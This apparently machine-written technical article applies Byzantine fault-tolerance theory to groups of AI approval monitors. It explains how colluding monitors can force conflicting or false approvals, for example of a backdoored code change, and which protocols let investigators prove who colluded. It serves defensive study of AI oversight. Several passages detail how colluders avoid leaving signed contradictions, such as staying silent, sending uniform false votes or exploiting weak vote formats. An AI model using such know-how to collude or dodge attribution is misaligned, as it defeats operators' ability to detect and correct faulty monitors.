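# Detecting and identifying colluding AI monitors when more of them are faulty than the system tolerates

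## Groups of AI monitors and the number of faults they tolerate

An AI monitor is an AI model that checks the work of another model. Before an AI agent pays an invoice, sends a message or changes code, the monitor reads the proposed action and returns a verdict on whether it may go ahead. Operators who do not fully trust any one model can have several monitors check the same action and combine their verdicts, and can also have the monitors check one another's work. The operators then rely less on each monitor, but they still have to trust the group to some extent. A monitor may be wrong, an attacker may have fooled it, or it may be colluding with other monitors to approve an action that should be stopped.

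Distributed computing, the study of machines that cooperate by exchanging messages, has dealt with groups of this kind since around 1980. Its central results establish how many members can misbehave before the group becomes unreliable. Here n is the number of monitors, t is the number of faulty monitors the design tolerates, and f is the number that are actually faulty. When f is at most t, theorems guarantee the outcome. The hard case is when more than t monitors collude to produce a wrong outcome, and those theorems no longer apply.

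### Faults, signatures and timing

In Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), each monitor attaches a digital signature to its verdict. Only that monitor can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. A gateway, which Zanolini assumes to be honest, collects the signed verdicts and carries out the action only if they satisfy a fixed rule. Some monitors may run as intended and still return a wrong verdict because somebody tampered with their input. Others may deviate in any way, including by lying and coordinating with one another. Computer scientists call this unrestricted misbehaviour a Byzantine fault.

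The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which pictures the machines as generals, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a battle plan by messenger. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) had already proved that the honest members can agree only if n is at least 3f + 1. Three computers therefore cannot tolerate one faulty member, although engineers had generally assumed that the two good ones would outvote it. Suppose computers A, B and C exchange clock readings, and C, which is faulty, reports 1 to A and 2 to B. B then tells A that C reported 2, and A cannot tell whether C gave two different readings or B is misquoting C. B is in the same position. More rounds of messages do not help, because C can keep up both stories indefinitely.

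If C signs its reports, however, B can forward the signed 2, and A then holds two conflicting statements that only C could have made. These expose C's equivocation, the sending of conflicting statements to different recipients. Pease and colleagues found that with signatures, the honest members can agree however many of the others are faulty. Members pass signed values to one another for f + 1 rounds, long enough for anything that one honest member accepts to reach every other honest member. The honest members then all compute from the same collection of values, and if it holds two different values from C, they all leave C's entry blank.

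That result assumes a synchronous network, in which every message arrives within a known time, so a member who has sent nothing by the deadline must be faulty. Real networks do not always meet this assumption, so Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1984) studied weaker ones in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. In the version used most often, messages may be delayed without limit until some unknown moment and arrive within a known bound afterwards. Because nobody knows when that moment has passed, members cannot conclude from silence that another member is faulty. This seems the safer assumption for AI monitors that run on several companies' servers, where a verdict can go missing because a usage quota ran out. Dwork and colleagues proved that under partial synchrony the requirement returns to n > 3f, with or without signatures.

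### Two thresholds from overlapping quorums

The number three falls out of a short calculation. Call a set of monitors a quorum if their agreement is enough for a decision, and let every quorum have q members. Faulty monitors may refuse to answer, and the group cannot wait for them, so the honest monitors must be able to fill a quorum by themselves:

q ≤ n − f.

The group must also never reach two conflicting decisions. Any two quorums of size q have at least 2q − n members in common. An honest monitor signs only one of two conflicting decisions, so if the overlap contains even one honest monitor, the two quorums cannot both form. To guarantee that, the overlap has to be larger than the number of faulty monitors:

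2q − n > f.

The largest permitted q is n − f. Substituting it into the second condition gives n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. Tolerating t faults therefore requires at least 3t + 1 monitors, and with exactly that many, each quorum has 2t + 1 members.

No scheme can avoid this limit. Suppose six monitors, two of them faulty, are divided into three pairs, P, Q and R. P must be able to decide without hearing from Q, since Q might be the faulty pair and stay silent, and Q must be able to decide without P for the same reason. If R is the faulty pair and the network delays the messages between P and Q, R can join P in reaching one decision and Q in reaching the opposite one.

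Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a working system on the bound, usually called PBFT. One member proposes a decision, the others confirm it in two rounds of signed votes, and if the proposer stalls or misbehaves, another takes over. A file server running on it was only 3% slower than an ordinary one. Their analysis allows a single adversary to coordinate all the faulty members, so the system tolerates collusion among AI monitors as long as no more than t of them take part.

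A lower threshold applies when the question has one right answer, such as whether the payee and amount on a payment match the order, and a single honest party collects the replies. Suppose the gateway accepts a verdict once f + 1 monitors have signed it. At least one signer is honest, and honest monitors sign only true verdicts, so the accepted verdict is true. Faulty monitors may refuse to sign, so the n − f honest monitors must be able to supply f + 1 signatures themselves, which requires n > 2f. With fewer monitors, the gateway cannot always determine the right verdict. For example, if any three of six monitors may be faulty, and three sign "good" and three sign "bad", the action could be good with three faulty monitors signing "bad", or bad with three faulty monitors signing "good".

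A group of monitors needs another f members to reach agreement on matters of judgement. On a factual question, every honest monitor gives the same answer, so one honest signature is enough to establish it. On a matter of judgement, such as whether an e-mail is appropriate, two honest monitors may differ. An honest signature then shows only that one honest monitor found the ruling acceptable, and another may have signed the opposite. Two conflicting decisions are impossible only if some honest monitor would have had to sign both, and the group needs the extra members to guarantee that overlap. Zanolini points out that factual questions have the same problem if the agent can show different versions of its action to different monitors, because each version may then receive a truthful verdict. A gateway prevents this by receiving one copy of the action and forwarding it to every monitor.

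One system can use both thresholds. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) uses 3f + 1 cheap, generic servers to agree on the order of requests, and a separate group of only 2g + 1 expensive servers, of which g can be faulty, to compute the answers. An operator of AI monitors might want the same split, since running a large model costs far more than counting signatures.

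### Seven monitors, three colluders

Suppose seven monitors, A to G, rule on changes that a coding agent wants to make to a company's software. The group tolerates t = 2 faulty members, so n = 3t + 1 = 7, and a decision needs the signatures of five. Any two sets of five monitors share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members.

Suppose monitors F and G collude to make some recipients accept "merge" and others accept "hold" for the same change. Each decision needs signatures from five of the seven monitors, so the two sets of signers must share at least three. F and G can sign both decisions, but an honest monitor would also have to do so, and it will not, so the plan fails. F and G also gain nothing by staying silent, because the other five can form a quorum without them.

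Now suppose E joins F and G. The decision is a judgement call on which A and B favour merging, C and D favour holding, and messages between the two pairs are running late. E, F and G send signed votes for "merge" to A and B, and signed votes for "hold" to C and D. A and B see five valid signatures for merging, while C and D see five for holding. Both pairs have followed the rules and accepted opposite decisions. This is a safety violation, which occurs when two honest participants accept conflicting decisions. If the colluders had instead sent nothing, the four honest monitors would have waited for a fifth signature that never came. That is a liveness violation, which occurs when a required decision does not arrive in time.

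Changing the number of signatures changes which failure takes the fewest faulty monitors to cause, but it does not prevent failure. The table gives the smallest number of faulty monitors that can cause each failure in a group of seven.

| Signatures required | Conflicting decisions on a judgement | False verdict on a factual question | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
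| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

For judgements, five signatures is the best choice, and the group fails if three monitors collude. For factual questions sent to one honest gateway, four is best, and the group tolerates three colluders. So E, F and G cannot get a false statement of fact past a gateway that requires four signatures, but they can do damage on judgements, where honest monitors can disagree.

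### From distributed computing to AI safety

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, proposed building AI systems on these lines. They treat an unreliable or deceptive model as a Byzantine participant, run 3f + 1 models on the same input and act only on an output that 2f + 1 of them endorse, with PBFT as the suggested protocol. The models should differ in architecture, training data and supplier, so that they do not all make the same mistake. The precedent they cite is the Space Shuttle, which flew with four redundant computers running the same software and a fifth running independently written code as a backup.

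The paper offers an architecture and an analogy but no experiment or new theorem, and the guarantees it describes are the classical ones. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge much of what the analogy leaves out. Tolerating one fault takes four times the computation. The guarantee fails if one design flaw can make more than f models faulty at once, and models that share a flawed objective may agree on a bad decision every time. They are less careful when they write that agreement on a correct outcome is assured as long as a majority of the models are correct. A bare majority is enough for factual questions with one honest collector, but not for models that must agree among themselves over an unreliable network, as the preceding example of E, F and G against an honest majority of four shows.

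Two of deVadoss and Artzt's suggestions also look weak against collusion. One is to give more weight to models that report more confidence. *CP-WBFT*, a later scheme for groups of language models, also relies on self-reported confidence, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that this assumes faulty agents report their confidence honestly. The other suggestion is to flag or restart any model that often disagrees with the consensus. This works while the honest models make up the consensus. But if three of seven monitors collude, they need only get two honest monitors to agree with them in a series of borderline cases to make the other two honest monitors look deviant. deVadoss and Artzt do not discuss how to identify colluders when there are more than f of them.

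*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to language models, because their outputs are random, their reasoning is opaque and the number of compromised agents can change over time. The objection about randomness seems overstated. The theorems already allow Byzantine participants to do anything, and honest monitors whose answers vary can be treated as monitors making a judgement, a case that n > 3f covers. But the voting does have to follow a protocol. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of four to sixteen agents built on two small Qwen3 models tried to agree on a number through discussion. Larger groups did worse even with no faulty agent present, and a single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise found that prompted agents failed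 to agree even when the number of faulty agents was well within the limit set by n ≥ 3f + 1. Stronger models may do better, but the sensible course is to have ordinary software count the signatures and the models supply only the verdicts.

A monitor can be honest in the sense of following the protocol and still give a wrong answer. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes validators that authenticate properly, answer on time and never equivocate, but still approve an invalid change together, such as one that gives an account write access it should not have. When the question is factual, such monitors have to count towards f, although nobody corrupted them and they may never have coordinated.

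This makes f hard to know in advance. An operator chooses t when setting up the group, but f depends on what attackers, training and shared weaknesses have done to the models since, so f can exceed t. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines which faulty participants can be identified after that happens and the usual guarantees lapse. In the seven-monitor group, the honest members still have five signatures for merging and five for holding, with E, F and G signing both. If those three had stayed silent instead, there would be no conflicting signatures to compare.

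## What can be proved against a monitor

An operator can know that some monitor misbehaved without knowing which one. *Distributed Security* (2026) separates detection from attribution in its definition of an accountable system. Detection establishes that misbehaviour occurred, and attribution identifies those responsible with cryptographic certainty. *The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) gives an example of detection without attribution. Two computers each send a number between 1 and 10 to a third, which adds them and reports the total to a fourth. If the fourth computer receives a total of 23, it can detect a fault, because two numbers in that range add up to at most 20. But it can't identify the faulty computer from the total, since either sender may have sent too large a number or the third computer may have added wrongly.

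Suspicion is a weaker finding than attribution. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which computers audit one another. The system permanently marks a participant as exposed once another participant holds proof of its misbehaviour. It marks a participant as suspected only while that participant has failed to acknowledge a message or answer a challenge. An operator can reasonably route work around a suspected monitor, but permanently removing monitors on suspicion alone would also remove honest ones whose replies were delayed by a slow network.

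### Proof of guilt

Permanently removing a monitor requires proof of its guilt. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) defines a proof of guilt as a set of messages that honest participants could all receive only if the accused participant broke the protocol's rules, whatever the message delays and whatever the other participants do. Colluders therefore cannot frame an honest monitor, however many of them there are, because an honest monitor never signs an incriminating set of messages and nobody else can produce its signature. This protection fails if the signing key is stolen. An intruder who copies the key from the monitor's server can forge a proof against a model that did nothing wrong.

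*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for an accountable protocol. It must never accuse an honest participant, and it must guarantee to name a fairly large set of guilty ones. Either requirement alone is trivial to meet, the first by naming nobody and the second by naming everybody. *Brief Announcement: Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli) sets a minimum size for the guilty set. If two honest participants decide differently, every honest participant must eventually be able to compute a list of at least t + 1 names, all of them Byzantine.

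A protocol cannot generally promise to name more than t + 1 faulty participants, because that many may be enough to cause the violation. In the group of seven monitors, where E, F and G caused the violation alone, it can promise only three names. If D had also colluded but had voted only for "hold", its messages would be the same as those of an honest monitor that favoured holding, and the proof would still name only E, F and G.

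### Faults, transcripts and names

Sheng and colleagues use three numbers, (m, k, d), to describe how well a protocol lets an investigator prove who was faulty. Suppose that more than t but at most m participants are faulty, and that two honest participants have accepted conflicting decisions. The protocol has (m, k, d)-forensic support if an investigator can use the transcripts of k honest participants, meaning all the messages they received, to produce irrefutable proof against at least d faulty ones. PBFT with every message signed has (2t, 1, t + 1)-forensic support. For seven monitors this is (4, 1, 3), so if three or four collude, an investigator can convict at least three of them using the conflicting decisions and one honest monitor's transcript.

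A small change to a protocol can remove this support without making the protocol less safe at up to t faults. One version of PBFT authenticates votes with codes made from a key that the sender and receiver share. The receiver can tell that a vote is genuine, but it could have made the same code itself, so it cannot prove to an outsider who sent the vote. For this version d is 0, even when only t + 1 participants are faulty and the transcripts of all 2t honest ones are available.

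A proof that somebody already holds remains valid when more than m monitors are faulty. Sheng and colleagues require a proof to convince any outsider without assumptions about how many participants are honest. If five of the seven monitors collude, PBFT no longer guarantees that an investigator will find incriminating messages, but two contradictory votes signed by E still prove E's guilt. Other protocols have a higher m. According to Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, suitable designs yield certificates of guilt after a safety violation even if only two participants are honest, the fewest that can disagree.

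Some certificates prove guilt only under certain conditions. For cases where decisions fail to arrive, Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues define a certificate of guilt as a message that could never appear if the accused were honest, provided that f stays within a set bound and the network is not too slow for too much of the time. In their protocol, a certificate consists of accusations from a majority of monitors, such as four out of seven. If three of the seven collude, at least one accuser must be honest, so the accusation is sound. If four collude, they can produce the same certificate against A even if A is honest, and nobody can tell the difference by inspecting it.

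This is awkward after a failure, when the operator has just learned that f exceeded one bound and must now trust that it did not exceed another. In a group of seven, the certificate helps only if exactly three monitors are faulty, because the group already tolerates two and the certificate requires an honest majority.

### Equivocation, silence and false verdicts

Whether any proof exists depends on what the colluders did. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov sorted all possible faults by what honest participants could work out if they pooled their signed messages:

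| Fault | What the honest participants can work out |
|---|---|
| Commission | The messages they hold could not all have come from participants that followed the rules. |
| Omission | Somebody broke the rules, but only if a certain message was really never sent. |
| Ambiguous | Somebody is faulty, but perhaps nobody among the participants under suspicion. |
| Non-observable | Everything they have seen fits a run in which everyone followed the rules. |

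They proved that a general method for exposing culprits can exist only for commission and omission faults. The total of 23 is an ambiguous fault if only the adding computer is suspected. Suspecting all three computers makes the fault detectable, but the accusation is then less specific.

Suppose monitor G is voting on a proposed software change. It sends A a signed "merge" vote and C a signed "hold" vote in the same round, although the rules allow only one vote per round. This is equivocation, and once A and C compare messages, they have a proof of guilt that anyone can check. If the signature covered only the word "merge", G's defenders could say that the vote was for a different change. In He and Yu's design, the signed statement therefore includes the round, a short digital fingerprint of the proposed action, and identifiers for the state of the system and the evidence supplied. Proofs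 from overlapping quorums rely on the same kind of contradiction, because a safety violation can force several colluders to sign conflicting votes.

*Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks*, by Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, distinguishes equivocation from another commission fault, evasion. A monitor commits evasion when it sends a message that the messages it has received so far do not permit, for example if G casts a second-round vote for "merge" before a quorum has voted for it in the first round. Evasion is harder to detect because the other monitors do not know everything that G has received. In the paper's solution, honest participants ignore a message until they have established the messages that led to it, which in the worst case multiplies communication by a factor on the order of n². The paper also proves that when messages can be delayed without a known limit,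 every irrevocable accusation has to rest on a commission fault, because any other basis could convict an honest participant.

Now suppose G sends no vote. A has no signed message to show an outsider. It can report that it waited an hour, but the vote may still be on its way, and the outsider cannot tell whether G failed to send it or A is lying about not having received it. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov conclude that an omission has no self-contained proof. Even on a synchronous network, where a missed deadline would convince A that G is faulty, A cannot prove to the outsider that G missed it. A certificate that a monitor stayed silent therefore has to combine statements from many monitors, so it depends on how many of them are honest.

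Finally, suppose G recognises a hidden back door in the change but signs "merge" anyway and sends the same vote to everyone. The signature proves that G cast the vote. But the vote proves guilt only if no honest monitor could have cast it, and an honest monitor that overlooked the back door would have cast the same vote.

### Why a false verdict breaks no rule

In their work on the honest quorum problem, He and Yu prove that monitors can approve an invalid action even when all of them follow the protocol and none collude. In their proof, every monitor is honest, but a quorum misjudges the same action on the same evidence, and the resulting votes pass every check in the protocol.

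Colluders can send exactly the same messages. The argument that nobody can convict them on those messages has four premises:

1. The rules that other participants can check concern the form of a vote. A monitor must sign it, tie it to the right case, send it on time and send only one.
2. The rules permit either verdict. They cannot demand the correct one in a way that others could check, because nobody has a program that computes it. That is why the operator uses AI monitors.
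3. Honest monitors make mistakes, so the protocol has possible runs in which an honest monitor returns the wrong verdict on this case.
4. The colluder sends everyone the same vote, so no second message contradicts it.

An honest monitor could therefore have cast the colluder's vote, so by definition the vote does not prove guilt. Five such votes don't prove guilt either, because no rule forbids five monitors from making the same mistake.

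An operator can do something about the second premise. For example, it can require monitors to sign "good" only when the payee and amount on a payment match the order. Anyone can repeat the comparison, so a signed "good" on a mismatch proves guilt. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. In a storage network where users may offer as much space as they like, a freeloader who offers none breaks no rule, but if the protocol sets a minimum, an audit can expose the freeloader. An operator could likewise make AI monitors sign narrow claims, such as that a change leaves the login code untouched, which could be proved false if they were. This works only for the parts of a verdict that can be tested. Whether a strange piece of code is a back door or merely clumsy will often remain a matter of judgement.

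The third premise applies even to gross errors. Proof of guilt requires a message that an honest monitor could never have sent, and a language model that usually does well can still fail on an easy case. A gross error may be a good reason to stop using a monitor, but concluding that no honest monitor would have made it is a judgement of probability.

He and Yu extend the result to any acceptance rule that considers only the votes and who signed them. If the rule accepts a set of votes that could have been produced whether the action was valid or invalid, it must accept in both situations because its input is the same. To guarantee that accepted actions are valid, a system also needs a program that decides validity, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many honest monitors will endorse the same invalid action. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that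 the visible evidence fits both situations, but this is often realistic for the cases that operators give to AI monitors.

Outside evidence can show whether a verdict was true, but not whether the monitor lied. Suppose the operator later runs the merged code in isolation and finds that the back door works. The five monitors that endorsed the change were wrong, but the finding is equally consistent with five honest mistakes and with collusion.

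The theorems on accountability do not fill this gap, because they apply only when honest participants' decisions conflict. Civit and colleagues note that their definition of a safety violation does not cover decisions that are merely wrong for the inputs. If every honest monitor accepts "merge", there is no conflict, so the guarantee of identifying t + 1 faulty monitors does not apply.

### Replaying a monitor's work

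An investigator can prove more by checking the computation behind a message, as PeerReview does. Each participant keeps a log of everything it sends and receives. Every entry has a fingerprint computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it, so altering an old entry changes all the later fingerprints. Participants sign the current fingerprint and attach it to their messages, which commits them to their log up to that point. Other participants, acting as witnesses, collect these signed fingerprints and check that they all belong to a single log, which exposes anyone who keeps different logs for different partners. The witnesses then feed the logged inputs to a reference copy of the participant's program and compare its outputs with those in the log. If the outputs differ, the log and the signed fingerprint prove the fault to anyone who repeats the run.

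PeerReview needs no limit on the total number of faulty participants, but it assumes that each participant either is honest or has at least one honest witness. If a colluder's witnesses are all colluding too, its misconduct may go unreported, but nobody can falsely expose an honest participant. If colluders E, F and G agree on a plan in private, an audit can find only what they then send to honest monitors. An audit also cannot verify information that comes from outside the system. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Exposing it would take other weather stations nearby or a satellite image.

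Auditing an AI monitor by replay, by running the same model on the same case, may not return the same verdict. PeerReview requires programs to be deterministic, and language models in ordinary use are not. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one input 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or fragment of a word), and got 80 different outputs. The outputs differed because computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling.

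Engineers disagree about how far they can remove this variation. *EigenAI* (2026) makes every run with the same settings bit-for-bit identical, so that comparing outputs settles a dispute. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular systems for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have also adopted a method for making outputs repeatable. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead calls exact reproduction infeasible, and checks that a run stays within an acceptable numerical distance of a model the provider committed to in advance. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the circumstances in which models are run. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, exact replay works when the model, software and device are all fixed, but in practice providers use different hardware and software. Monitors from several suppliers would also differ in these ways.

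Karvonen and colleagues devised a statistical test for such mixed settings. The provider and the verifier share the random seed used to choose tokens, so more than 98% of tokens match. Where they differ, the test measures how far the verifier's copy of the model scored its own choice above the provider's. The test needed no more than 300 tokens to distinguish the original model almost perfectly from one whose weights had been compressed to four bits. A single token is usually too little for a reliable decision, so a monitor that answers only "merge" would be hard to check on one case, but one that also writes out its reasoning would be easier. The test does not prove guilt, because any threshold that catches deviations may occasionally flag an honest provider.

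Even perfect replay would show only which model produced a verdict, and a colluding model would pass that check as easily as a sincere one. Karvonen and colleagues test whether an output fits a specification, which consists of the model and its weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. If somebody swapped G's model for another or edited its verdict, replay could reveal the change. But suppose G's own weights make it approve back doors whenever the code contains a certain comment. The replay would return "merge" again and confirm that G ran correctly, because it would run the same colluding model.

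Access to the weights can still help an investigation. An investigator could delete the suspicious comment and run the case again, and if the verdict changed, the comment must have influenced it. But the verdict would also change if the comment had misled an honest model, so the experiment would narrow down the cause without proving intent.

### What a trusted collector changes

Many groups of AI monitors would have an honest party at the centre, such as the gateway in Zanolini's design. Haeberlen and colleagues describe FullReview, a simplified version of PeerReview in which a trusted entity relays every message, so all honest participants observe the same messages in the same order. They call this assumption unrealistic and replace it with logs and witnesses, because they designed PeerReview for the internet, where participants may answer to different organisations. The assumption is much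 more reasonable for a single company that runs its own gateway.

Suppose the gateway sends all seven monitors the same copy of a case, collects their votes and makes the only decision. Equivocation then gains the colluders nothing. G cannot send conflicting verdicts to A and C, because it reports only to the gateway, and if it signs two verdicts on the same case, the gateway has proof. Silence is also easier to manage, because the gateway sets the deadline and everyone accepts its record of who missed it. However, a slow monitor still can't be distinguished from an obstructive one.

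False verdicts are still possible with a trusted collector. In He and Yu's model, every honest monitor already receives an identical package of evidence, and the honest quorum problem still arises. A trusted collector makes the group harder to defeat, since the group then needs only n > 2f on factual questions, but colluders who defeat the group can do so without contradicting themselves.

The split of the votes does not identify the colluding monitors either. If D, E, F and G approve a change with a back door and A, B and C vote against it, the gateway holds the same signatures as it would if the change were harmless and A, B and C were colluding to block it. Telling these cases apart requires other information, such as an independent check of the code or the results of tests the monitors ran on one another.

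## Identifying monitors that signed contradictory statements

Some groups of monitors have no honest gateway at their centre. Monitors that belong to several companies, for instance, may have to settle each case by exchanging votes, and each company may act on the decision its own monitor accepts. Colluders can then make honest monitors accept conflicting decisions, but to do so they usually have to sign a combination of statements that no honest monitor would sign. Sheng and colleagues worked out how an investigator can find those statements in several well-known protocols. Whether the search succeeds depends on small details of what the monitors sign and keep.

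### Two decisions in the same round

PBFT runs in numbered rounds, each with its own leader. In the version that Sheng and colleagues analyse, a round among seven monitors with t = 2 goes like this:

1. The leader proposes a decision, such as "merge".
2. Monitors that can support the proposal sign a first vote, and the leader combines five of these votes into a certificate.
3. A monitor that receives the certificate locks on the decision, meaning that it records the decision and the round number. It then signs a commit vote.
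4. The leader combines five commit votes into a commit certificate, and any monitor that receives it accepts the decision.

Suppose E, F and G again make A accept "merge" and C accept "hold" in the same round. A has a commit certificate with signatures from A, B, E, F and G, and C has one with signatures from C, D, E, F and G. Any two such quorums share at least t + 1 monitors, in this case E, F and G. An honest monitor signs only one commit vote per round, so all three are guilty. The two certificates alone prove this, however many monitors are faulty.

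The certificates have to show who signed them. Some protocols save space with threshold signatures, which merge many signatures into one. *SoK*, a survey of the Tendermint protocol by Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi (2026), points out that the merged signature no longer shows who signed. Sheng and colleagues therefore use a combined signature that comes with a list of the signers, although this can make messages longer.

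### Decisions in different rounds

Colluders can avoid signing two commit votes in one round by spreading the conflict over two rounds. If a round ends without a decision because the leader is slow or the network is down, a new leader takes over. Each monitor sends the new leader a signed report of its latest lock. The leader attaches five of these reports to its proposal and must propose the decision in the most recent lock they contain. If none contains a lock, the leader may propose any decision.

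With at most two faulty monitors, this rule protects any decision that an honest monitor has already accepted. Five monitors signed commit votes for that decision, so at least three honest monitors are locked on it, and any five reports include at least one from those three.

Three colluders, E, F and G, can evade the rule. In round 1, A, B, E, F and G sign commit votes for "merge", and A receives the certificate and accepts. C and D receive nothing because messages to them are late. In round 2, F is the leader and collects reports from C, D, E, F and G. C and D truthfully report that they have no lock, and E, F and G falsely report the same. F proposes "hold", the same five monitors vote for it, and C accepts.

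The offence here is signing a false report. No monitor voted twice in one round, so a search for double votes finds nothing. Signing "merge" in round 1 and "hold" in round 2 is not an offence either. If F's proposal had reached B, B would have been right to vote for "hold", because the five signed reports showed no lock. To find the offenders, an investigator compares the monitors that signed commit votes in round 1 (A, B, E, F and G) with those that sent the reports for round 2 (C, D, E, F and G). E, F and G are again in both groups. Each signed a commit vote, which the rules allow only after locking, and then signed a report that omitted the lock.

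The investigator has to use reports from the right round, because once a majority has locked on "hold" in round 2, an honest B may update its own lock and truthfully report "hold" in round 3. So the investigator asks every monitor for the earliest proposal after round 1 whose reports contain no lock newer than round 1, and needs only one honest reply. If those reports contain two conflicting locks from a single earlier round, at least three monitors signed both of the certificates behind the locks and are guilty of double voting.

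If D joins the colluders, so that f = 4, the investigator can still name at least three of them. Four colluders cannot fill a quorum of five, so at least one honest monitor must vote in round 2. That monitor receives the reports before it votes, so its transcript contains the evidence.

With five colluders, PBFT no longer guarantees that even one of them can be identified. Suppose only A and B are honest. A accepts "merge" in round 1 as before. Later, the colluders send B a commit certificate for "hold" from round 3, signed by C, D, E, F and G. B accepts it without having seen anything else from that round. E, F and G have signed commit votes for both decisions, but this doesn't prove they colluded, because an honest monitor could have done the same if the reports in round 2 had released it from its lock. The five colluders can run round 2 among themselves, so the honest monitors may have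 no record of it.

### One extra field in a vote

HotStuff, a similar, later protocol, needs fewer and shorter messages. A new leader's proposal includes only the most recent certificate the leader knows of, instead of five reports. A locked monitor may switch to another decision only if this certificate is newer than its lock.

This saving removes the signed reports used to convict colluders in PBFT, so the investigator has to work from the votes. Suppose E, F and G signed commit votes for "merge" in round 5 and then voted for "hold" in round 7. They are guilty if the leader in round 7 attached a certificate from round 4, which was too old to justify switching. If the certificate came from round 6, they did nothing wrong.

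Sheng and colleagues compare three versions of HotStuff that differ only in what a monitor adds to its first vote. In HotStuff-view, the monitor adds the round number of the attached certificate. A vote for "hold" that cites round 4 contradicts a commit vote for "merge" in round 5, so a monitor's signatures on both prove its guilt. When f is at most 4, the colluders can't avoid this by writing a false number, because a certificate combines five identical votes. At least one of those votes comes from an honest monitor, which writes the true number.

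In HotStuff-null, the vote has no such field. Sheng and colleagues construct a case in which the transcripts of A, B, C and D fit two histories. In the first, E, F and G colluded, and E and F switched to "hold" without justification. In the second, A, B and G colluded to produce a certificate for "hold" in round 6, and E and F were right to switch when they saw it. G is guilty in both histories, so an investigator can identify only G. If four monitors may be faulty, the investigator is not guaranteed to identify even G. With the extra field, the votes of E and F would record round 4 in the first history and round 6 in the second, so the investigator could tell which had happened.

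HotStuff-hash, which corresponds to the basic published protocol, falls in between. Its votes contain a digital fingerprint of the certificate. The fingerprint doesn't reveal a round number, but an investigator can match it to the leader's original message. One honest monitor may have the votes and another the message, so the investigator may need transcripts from t + 1 honest monitors, which means three in a group of seven.

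Participants in Tendermint, which secures the Cosmos Hub and many other blockchains, lose part of a deposit if they sign conflicting votes in one round. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe another offence, called amnesia, in which a participant locked on one block later supports another without the votes that would justify switching. Tendermint does not punish amnesia, and the signed votes alone do not prove it. A new leader in Tendermint does not collect signed reports of locks.

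Adding the field can also incriminate an honest monitor if the voting rule is slightly too loose. Suppose honest B locks on "merge" in round 5 and properly switches its lock to "hold" in round 6. In round 7, a leader proposes "hold" again but attaches an old certificate from round 4. The original HotStuff rule lets B vote for the proposal because B is already locked on "hold". B's new vote then cites round 4, which looks exactly like a colluder's vote when compared with B's commit vote from round 5. Sheng and colleagues fixed this by requiring the attached certificate to match the round of the monitor's lock when the proposed decision is the same as the locked one. They argue that this does not affect the protocol's safety or its ability to make progress.

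### Results for the main protocols

The table gives the results in the (m, k, d) notation, for n = 3t + 1. The last column shows how many culprits an investigator can always name when three, four or five of seven monitors are faulty.

| Protocol | m | k | d | Names guaranteed at f = 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | 2t | 1 | t + 1 | 3, 3, 0 |
| HotStuff-view | 2t | 1 | t + 1 | 3, 3, 0 |
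| VABA | 2t | 1 | t + 1 | 3, 3, 0 |
| HotStuff-hash | 2t | t + 1 | t + 1 | 3, 3, 0 |
| LibraBFT | n − 2 | 1 | t + 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| HotStuff-null | t + 1 | 2t | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| PBFT with shared-key codes | t + 1 | 2t | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Algorand | t + 1 | 2t | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the last three rows, m and k describe the easiest possible case for the investigator, where only t + 1 monitors are faulty and the investigator has the transcripts of all 2t honest ones. Every protocol except HotStuff-null either lets an investigator name t + 1 culprits or does not guarantee that they can name any.

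VABA is designed for networks that never guarantee messages will arrive on time. Every participant leads its own HotStuff-like run, and a random draw then determines whose run counts. An investigator therefore also has to establish who won each draw, but the rest of the analysis is the same as for HotStuff-view. This analysis relies on small changes that Sheng and colleagues made to VABA, including adding the round number to votes. In Algorand, randomly chosen committees vote, and a participant is allowed to change its vote if too few messages have arrived. Colluders can exploit that rule by withholding votes, which leaves no contradictory signatures.

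LibraBFT is a version of HotStuff for blockchains. Each vote contains a fingerprint of a whole block, and the block contains the earlier certificate. Participants must receive a block before they can vote for it or accept it, so any honest participant that accepts a decision has the entire chain of blocks leading to it, including every certificate an investigator needs.

### Adding accountability to an existing protocol

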